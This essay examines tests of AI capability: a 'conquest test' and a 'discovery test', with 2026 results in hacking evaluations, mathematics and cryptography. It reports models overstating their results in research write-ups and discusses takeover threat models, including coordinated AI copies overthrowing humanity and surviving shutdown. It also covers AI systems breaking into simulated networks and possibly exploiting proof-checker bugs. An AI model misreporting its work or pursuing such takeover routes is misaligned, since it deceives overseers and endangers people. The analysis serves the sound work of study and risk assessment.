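*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects that Bostrom's explanation of why a superintelligence would have the superpowers again raises the problem of defining intelligence. It finds three meanings of "intelligence" in the book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Only the first makes all six superpowers likely, because manipulation and research are among the tasks humans can do. A machine that excelled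 only at planning might be very bad at language.

This is a good objection to anyone who says that an AI could conquer us because it is superintelligent. They need to say which kind of intelligence they mean and how it leads to victory. The objection has less force against the conquest test, because an examiner can measure hacking or persuasion without inferring either from intelligence.

Even a real superpower may not be enough for conquest. Members of the reading group discussed a hypothetical AI that gathered much of the world's wealth by trading shares. One replied that governments would close the stock markets before they allowed that. An AI that wins only under rules set by people can lose its advantage when they change the rules.

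### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without superpowers, because there would be so many of them. He assumes that each system can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer.

His estimate relies on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to work out how much computing a human-level AI might need. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so a developer who could afford to train one could afford to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy uses 10^14 operations per second:

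10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each with as much computing as the training took. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money that would pay for more hardware, which could raise their number into the billions.

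The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure with his training compute would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He says her central assumptions taken together would give more copies, but later than 2036, the date he had in mind. The calculation is for a hypothetical system, so it doesn't show how many copies of today's models anyone could run.

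Critics ask how programs without bodies could defeat anyone. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. He argues that we should worry about such people even though they could never touch us. Critics also point out that people could turn off the servers. He agrees this would make things harder for the AIs but doubts it would stop a very large population of them, and he calls his account of how they might survive speculative.

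The argument depends most on whether the AIs would act together. Karnofsky starts by assuming that they "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and he makes the same assumption when answering those who expect rival companies' AIs to keep each other in check. Hundreds of millions of people have never acted as one. Copies of a single model might coordinate more easily because they would have the same training, but copies working for competing firms under different instructions might not cooperate at all.

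### Would victory prove superior intelligence?

Karnofsky's copies could win without any of them being cleverer than a skilled person. The whole population of copies would be far more capable than any individual, so one could argue that the population is the right thing to assess. But humanity is also a population, so the contest would be between two groups of similarly able minds, and the copies might win through speed, numbers or better coordination.

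Small groups have sometimes beaten large ones without obviously being more intelligent. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, describes three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and by 1521 he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even bigger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did, but by 1513 he had taken key ports around the Indian Ocean.

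Kokotajlo attributes these victories to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning, each "better but not that much better" than what their opponents had. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training in how to use it would have taken Mexico. He also doubts that one small part of the world produced so many exceptionally talented commanders at once. He attributes their cunning to experience, since the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts along the African coast for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

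The conquerors also had help from local people. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so at least 98% of his soldiers were not Spanish. A list of the Spaniards' abilities, drawn up before they landed, would have left out the most important factor, how many of the neighbouring peoples wanted to be rid of the Aztecs.

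Disease may have mattered more than cunning in the conquest of the Americas. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argues that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the main cause. The commenter cites estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and says it had already killed the emperor and started a war of succession before Pizarro arrived. The commenter adds that Europeans failed to conquer much of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans, unlike Native Americans, had immunity to these diseases.

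Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped this caveat after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaigns are his best evidence, because Afonso had no help from plague or civil war. They are weaker evidence about conquering whole peoples, since Afonso wanted ports and did not overthrow the empires behind them.

If the commenter is right about the Americas, a virus, which has no intelligence, did much of what people usually credit to the conquistadors. Passing the conquest test is therefore not enough to show superior intelligence. Kokotajlo's own explanation leads to the same conclusion. He argues that an AI might take over with only a modest advantage, or with no advantage in cunning if he has misread the history. The smaller the advantage a conqueror needs, the weaker conquest is as evidence of superior intelligence.

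A defender of the test could exclude viruses because they can't *try* to do anything, but this brings back the kind of word that the test was supposed to avoid, since people who disagree about whether machines think will also disagree about whether they try. It would be better to vary the conditions. MIRI uses "intelligence" for the sort of power that an agent would keep if it were physically weaker or in different surroundings. A virus wins only against people without immunity, and it can't switch to another method when its first one fails. A single victory by a machine could have many explanations, but if it kept winning from different starting positions, against opponents who had prepared for its last attack, its success would be hard to explain without crediting it with something like planning.

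The explanation also matters to people who don't care about definitions, because the right defense depends on it. Limiting the supply of computers would help against an enemy that wins by numbers, but would do little against one that wins because a government has put it in charge of the weapons.

### Ability without the wish

The test can also miss a very capable machine that doesn't try to conquer anyone. LeCun said on the podcast where he dismissed general intelligence, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." According to The Decoder, he has long held that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing in their book that superintelligent machines would pursue goals nobody intended and would achieve them better by taking resources people need to survive.

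This disagreement is about the motives machines would have, so it doesn't affect whether AI could win "if it tried". LeCun could consistently say that a future AI will be able to defeat humanity but will never do so. Karnofsky likewise postpones the question of motive, arguing that we should worry about anything able to end civilisation before we work out whether it has a reason to. Peace between people and AI is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't win, since an AI that could win may have no motive to fight.

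### Ability without the means

A machine also needs a way to act. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) points out that humans keep lions in zoos, but lions would kill a person who stood among them with no materials for making anything. The FAQ also imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. If it could do nothing outside the cave, it would fail the conquest test, however intelligent it was. The FAQ calls such a machine "possibly safe but definitely useless", because its owners would benefit only by acting on its answers, which would give it some influence.

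According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that often works on national security, judged that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at the time. It could still do considerable damage if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. These conditions are not mental abilities, since two copies of the same program could differ in all of them.

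Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their scepticism on this gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, argue that human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence, and say that "superintelligence" is incoherent once the two are separated. Kapoor also said, in a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they have power in the real world. The distinction is useful, but the charge of incoherence goes too far. We can ask about capability and power separately, and a machine may have a lot of one and little of the other.

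Power among humans depends on position as well as ability. A king's cleverest son may inherit the throne even though thousands of subjects are cleverer, because they were never candidates. Similarly, a trading program slightly better than any human trader might still earn less than a bank with more money and better contacts. This argument is weaker across species, since no chimpanzee could run a kingdom even if it inherited one. Position can't entirely replace ability, and it matters most when the difference in ability is small.

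#### How much can thinking speed up?

Waiting for materials and experiments also limits how much a faster thinker can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for deliveries and experiments. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need 20 days, so it would finish only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *x* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*x*.

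Even MIRI, which stresses the advantages of speed, grants that an AI might need a giant particle accelerator for some discovery, and that the resources to build it could then matter more than how fast the AI thinks. Such an AI would also be easier for people to monitor.

But the waiting time may not be fixed. For a mind a million times faster than ours, a week's wait for a delivery would amount to about 19,000 years of thinking, and it might use some of that time to find a method that didn't need the delivery. Those who expect AI to transform the world within months believe that clever enough planning would remove most of the waiting. Sceptics reply that many experiments can't be sped up. A better calculation sometimes replaces an experiment, but nobody has found a way to learn the ten-year effects of a drug in a week. The fraction *x* is different for each project, and nobody has measured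 it for conquering the world.

### Why nobody can run the test

If a machine passed a properly run conquest test, the experimenter would be among the conquered and unable to publish the result. A negative result would show only that one attempt had failed, perhaps because the machine was unlucky or had too little access. So there is no record of trials from which to calculate a probability. Axios states that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and that insiders' figures are best guesses.

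Analysts can work through scenarios instead, as RAND did for nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer presented the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND found extinction through AI possible but extremely difficult, with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. These results concern extinction, so they are less reassuring about defeat in Karnofsky's sense, which an AI could achieve while billions of people were still alive.

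### Measuring the parts

Nobody can test for conquest as a whole, so researchers measure abilities it would probably require. Hacking, the fourth superpower on Bostrom's list, is among the easiest to test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, against a small, weakly defended network.

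Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. This network had stronger security, and AISI hadn't planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 a head start.

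Researchers measure a model's capacity for long autonomous work by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can finish. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit research group, implied a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months. Two newer models had already exceeded AISI's trend, and they did so well on its longest tasks that it could no longer determine their limit. Only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more and none would take more than twelve, whereas a campaign against humanity would presumably take longer.

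These tests usually include planning as part of another task. For instance, AISI's first simulated attack has 32 steps, so a model has to keep track of a plan to finish it. Persuasion is harder to study realistically. An experimenter can ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model, but a changed answer in a questionnaire doesn't show that the model could persuade a general to disobey orders.

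#### From the parts to the whole

Suppose a campaign had ten stages and an AI had a 90% chance of getting through each. If the chances were independent, it would get through all ten only 35% of the time. If it could try each stage twice, its chance of getting through all ten would rise to 90%. Real opponents would complicate both calculations, because a failed first attempt would put them on guard. So even someone who knew the AI's exact score for every stage could be badly wrong about who would win.

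The tests also use a different comparison group from Bostrom's. AISI measures tasks by how many hours they take a single expert, while Bostrom's superpowers have to exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The rest of civilisation now has AI too, and AISI points out that AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers. A model that outperforms any single security expert may therefore still lose to thousands of experts using the same model.

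Good results in one area may also be a poor guide to ability in others, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel warned about IQ scores. When Altman told Axios in September 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", he was describing individual capabilities, not overall ability. Separate tests can also underestimate a model. A model that scores poorly on persuasion might not need to persuade anyone, or might be good enough at AI research to improve its own persuasion skills.

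The published results are therefore good evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous in particular ways, especially in computer security. They don't establish that any current model could defeat humanity, and they can't rule out that a later one could. Even a reliable answer to that question would leave open whether the machine was cleverer than we are, as four cases make clear:

| Case | Could it conquer? | Is it cleverer than humans? |
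|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | No | Only at chess |
| A pathogen | It could destroy a society that had no immunity, but couldn't rule one | No |
| Hundreds of millions of human-level copies | Perhaps, if they acted together and people couldn't turn them off | Not individually; as a group, it depends on the definition |
| A brilliant system with no access to the world | No, as long as it stays cut off | Yes |

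## Testing for the ability to explore and discover

The discovery test is whether an AI can discover or achieve something that humans have not been able to. Unlike with the conquest test, researchers could publish a positive result, and they ran the discovery test many times in 2026.

Testing whether an AI can make discoveries has two advantages over an exam. First, the AI can't have copied an answer that nobody had, whereas it may have met an exam question, or one very like it, in its training data. Second, an examiner usually has to know the answer, which makes it hard to examine anyone who knows more than the examiner. In mathematics, however, a computer can check a proof that no person could have found, and people who disagree about whether machines think can still accept the result.

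A machine that solves a problem experts have worked on for a century without success has done something they couldn't. Failure is less informative, because the experts failed too.

### Two earlier versions

Karnofsky proposed a demanding version in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which suggested watching for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. This means one or more systems that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid the arguments over AGI because he thought something narrower could be enough to transform the world. But his standard is much higher than solving a famous problem, because researchers also choose questions, build equipment, run experiments and notice mistakes. Any stage that only people could do would hold up the rest.

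Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more abstract version in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. The observer tries to predict the system's future outputs from its past ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error when an observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the output at a later time T. The two conditions, slightly simplified, are:

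- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with a higher expected error, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops studying the system falls further and further behind.
- **Learnability:** for any T, seeing more of the history lowers the expected error, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] for some t′ between t and T. An observer who keeps studying gets better at prediction.

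Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer, even though studying the earlier output helps the observer predict what comes next. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a Go program whose moves surprised professional players, who then learned from them. A machine that prints random digits isn't open-ended, because studying the earlier digits never helps anyone predict the next. Neither is a machine that prints the even numbers, because an observer soon learns the rule and is never surprised again.

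Observers can reach different verdicts under this definition. If no person could ever follow a machine's discoveries, the machine would not be open-ended for people, though it might be for another machine. This became a practical question in November 2026, when a mathematician released a proof 17 million lines long.

### A proof that nobody has read

The proof concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This would imply that the prime numbers are spread out very evenly. In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had raised the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October an OpenAI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the same zeros lie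 within a certain distance of the line. Human experts then worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. He and Claude had found the decisive ideas in about six weeks. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

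Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they confirmed four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, and not one that merely resembles it.
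4. Several independent checking programs, as well as Lean's own kernel, accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

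Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug to avoid proving a theorem. He had not seen an AI try this unless somebody had asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

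#### Did it answer the right question?

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they cared about. In September 2026 OpenAI used a large group of AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code.

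Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* treated this as the solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine likewise says that the prize version allows a mathematically smooth force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) disagrees, calling the version without a force the real Millennium problem because it is harder and more interesting. It adds that people also disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement captured the informal one.

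Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove that the equations can break down without any force, so the first argument now matters much less. But checking by computer could not have settled that argument while it lasted.

### Physics and cryptography

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its system's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had long used it without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The result is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, still open in late November, is the "mass gap", the claim that the theory's lightest particle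 has a mass above zero.

Cryptography is a different kind of test, because a successful attack breaks something experts tried to make unbreakable. HAWK, a method of signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, that would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

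The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing. Those 60 hours can't be compared directly with the two years of review, because reviewers have other work and spent an unknown part of that time on HAWK. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work will fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the same attack would cost about $100 after five years.

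*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. People had already solved these problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, so the result shows expert ability at superhuman speed and low cost more than it shows discovery. But several of the answers that the examiners first marked wrong were right, and the errors were in the human solutions, so grading against those solutions alone would have understated Astra's score.

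### Where people still do better

Epoch AI tried to test invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking two models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

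This is a clear failure, but the standard was high. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers who try to improve AI training don't find anything as good. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method. This shows how quickly a discovery test goes out of date, since later models may have access to the answer once it is public.

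In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. By Karnofsky's standard, the agents automated some stages of the research but failed to automate the whole process.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found the opposite for one important stage of research, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Models and human experts did this on eight open-ended research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. At that ratio, an investigation that takes the expert 100 hours of computing would take the model about 43. The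 models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can be very good at picking the next experiment and still not think of a new method. *TasteVal* also used a newer Claude than Epoch AI did, so some of the difference may come from improvements in the model.

Searches for high-rank elliptic curves show another limit. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its rational solutions are, and nobody knows whether there is a largest possible rank. Between August and November 2026, searches that used AI raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The curves are new and the records are real, so the searches pass the discovery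 test as it stands. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, though, someone who knew Elkies's technique would find each new record less surprising than someone who didn't.

A machine can also be superhuman by doing a great deal of ordinary work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months. But no one is an expert in all of those areas, and 23 such improvements would take one person years.

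Such successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the machine attempted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, from about 4,000 attempted problems. Even if each manuscript dealt with a different problem, the success rate would be about 18%, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* groups the manuscripts into only 372 families of results. No human group has produced anything like that many new theorems in one batch. But someone who gave the system a single open problem of their choice should probably have expected it to fail.

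### Whose discovery was it?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he didn't allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

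In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If so, the agents may have independently found what the Copenhagen team had already found. That would still be impressive, but it wouldn't be a discovery humans had been unable to make. The discovery test only works if nobody already knew the answer, and a search of the published literature can't establish that.

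Mathematicians have a similar argument about the Riemann proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas he knew from a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a gifted mathematician with Claude could do what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, but not that Claude would have succeeded with a less gifted partner or alone.

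#### How to tell

The names on a paper are poor evidence of who did the work, because they depend on company policy. OpenAI signs its mathematical results "OpenAI", Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind's researchers still sign their own names. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined many things, such as having the idea, writing the text and answering for mistakes. Only some of these matter when testing for discovery, since a machine that can't answer for its mistakes may still have had the idea.

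A detailed disclosure is better evidence. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) lists the seven lemmas and propositions that the mathematicians used AI to prove. They say they had reached their main ideas by February 2026 and list the talks where they presented them that spring, so a reader can check the dates. Their contribution is still hard to separate fully from the AI's, because they add that conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools were "extremely helpful" while they were developing those ideas.

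An experiment would be better still. For the enzyme, researchers could take a version of Claude that they know had no exposure to the Copenhagen work, give it the same databases and a neutral instruction, and see whether it finds the same system. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could give an archived model the problem without Alpöge's hints, and give mathematicians the hints without the model. If only the combination succeeded, the hints and the model would share the credit. These experiments would be expensive, but without them we have to rely on what the participants remember and choose to report.

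Failing to give earlier work proper credit doesn't by itself show that an AI discovered nothing. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof also wrote, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that the human work behind it had not received proper credit. That is a fair complaint about scholarship, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and we usually still credit them with discoveries. The mathematician Tim Gowers made this point about the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. He observed that the model used difficult mathematics that people had created, but that nobody credited a human with the solution, and he thought that was right.

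### Reaching other galaxies

Literal exploration is also a possible test. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation like ours might spread to other galaxies. It would take apart Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, and use the energy to launch probes that could copy themselves on arrival. About six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach more than 100 million galaxies, and at 99% of the speed of light about 4 billion.

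Machines suit such voyages much better than people do. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take around five million years to reach it. A machine could switch itself off for most of the journey, and it wouldn't need food, air or company. It could also carry the plans for a whole industry in a small space.

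An AI that reached Andromeda would have done something no human has done, but much of the achievement would be engineering and patience. A rather simple probe might survive a journey that would kill a brilliant scientist. Failure would also prove little, since Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might be unable to build Dyson spheres. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) jokes that when AI starts building a Dyson swarm, sceptics will say that such a simple engineering project was always trivial to automate.

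### Breadth

Häggström jokes about a fellow researcher who told him that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and he has a point, since hardly any humans have done so either. But choosing good questions is part of Karnofsky's standard, and people chose most of the famous problems in this section. A machine that posed questions mathematicians wanted to work on for decades would show an ability that none of the results here demonstrates.

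The best results also come from fields where checking is quick. A system that can test each attempt in minutes can discard thousands of bad ones and keep the one that works. Biologists can't do this as easily. In early October nobody knew what the CRISPR-like system does, and finding out may take long laboratory work. A new theory of why economies crash could take decades to test, and even then economists might not agree on the result.

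AI has produced superhuman results in mathematics and cryptography, sometimes with expert human partners. We can't infer from this that it would be superhuman at medicine, diplomacy or running a company, since its abilities may be uneven. The results also come from different systems and teams, so we can't credit them all to one system.

### Search and understanding

Those who think intelligence requires understanding can accept every result in this section without concluding that the systems are intelligent, because a program could pass the discovery test by search alone. It could write out every possible piece of Lean code, shortest first, and run a checker on each one. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that Lean can prove, but nobody would say that it understood mathematics.

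No real system finds proofs by trying every possible string of symbols. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more strings of 300 symbols than atoms in the observable universe, and the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. A system that finds such a proof in weeks must be extremely good at judging where to look. Some people would call that judgement understanding. Feser could reply that it is only a better way of manipulating symbols, in which case seeing a system prove another theorem wouldn't change his mind.

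In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof" because they think a proof must be something people can share and follow, and must give them insight. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Much of this disagreement disappears if we forbid the word "proof". Both sides can agree that computers have confirmed a chain of steps from the axioms to the Riemann hypothesis, and that no person yet understands the whole chain. They still disagree about what mathematicians should value. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026) separates the two matters by listing the November results in order of how far people have "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last.

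The lack of insight may not last. Experts have already explained the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so people can understand an AI proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 the draft had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove. If he or someone else completes such a guide, Alpöge and Claude's result might then count as a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's standard, even though what Claude did in November would be the same. Their standard depends on how much human readers have understood, so it is a poor measure of the machine that found the result.

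Explaining a proof is a separate ability that researchers could also test. They could give mathematicians a machine's explanation of a new method and see whether the mathematicians can then use the method on a problem the machine has never seen.

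## What still has to be agreed before a capability test can give an answer

In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, and scored exactly enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao responded with a thought experiment about the human contestants, which Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces. The students normally work alone, with pen and paper, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Tao imagined that the team leader instead gave them several days for each problem, let them use textbooks and the internet, had all six work together, or steered them away from dead ends. The leader might also collect six answers to each problem and submit only the best, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would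 still have written every solution, but a team that might not win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under these conditions.

Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they changed little, because almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly all of this help. Both seem right, because the test conditions matter most when the machine and the people are close in ability. Different conditions could change whether an AI beats the world's best students, but not whether it beats an ordinary student.

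Anyone who runs a capability test has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and the time and tools those people get. The tester also has to decide what counts as the machine, and whether to score its best attempt or what it can do every time.

### Which humans, with how much time and which tools

Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and give both the same instructions and tools. They want the sample to cover the full range of human ability, including abilities that people usually develop only through education. *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI experiments are chosen, used a much stronger group of experts, who had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Oxford. Each was paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting.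 At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. A model could therefore outperform everyone in Burnell's sample and still do worse than all of these experts.

The conditions under which people are tested can change whether an AI model outperforms them, even when the questions stay the same. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about pictures. In one condition, they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Online participants got 67% right in the first condition and 81% in the second. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only 6 beat those in the second.

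Published reports rarely give such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took the test, their expertise, how long they had and which tools they could use.

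### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one of the most demanding comparison groups yet proposed. It is a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. With 30,000 experts, that would be 300,000 years of work. A superintelligence would have to outperform such teams reliably on virtually all tasks that interest people, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

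Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would keep rising if the experts had the latest tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building another superintelligence and giving it the task, and no machine could ever count as better than humans. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence with 2010 technology.

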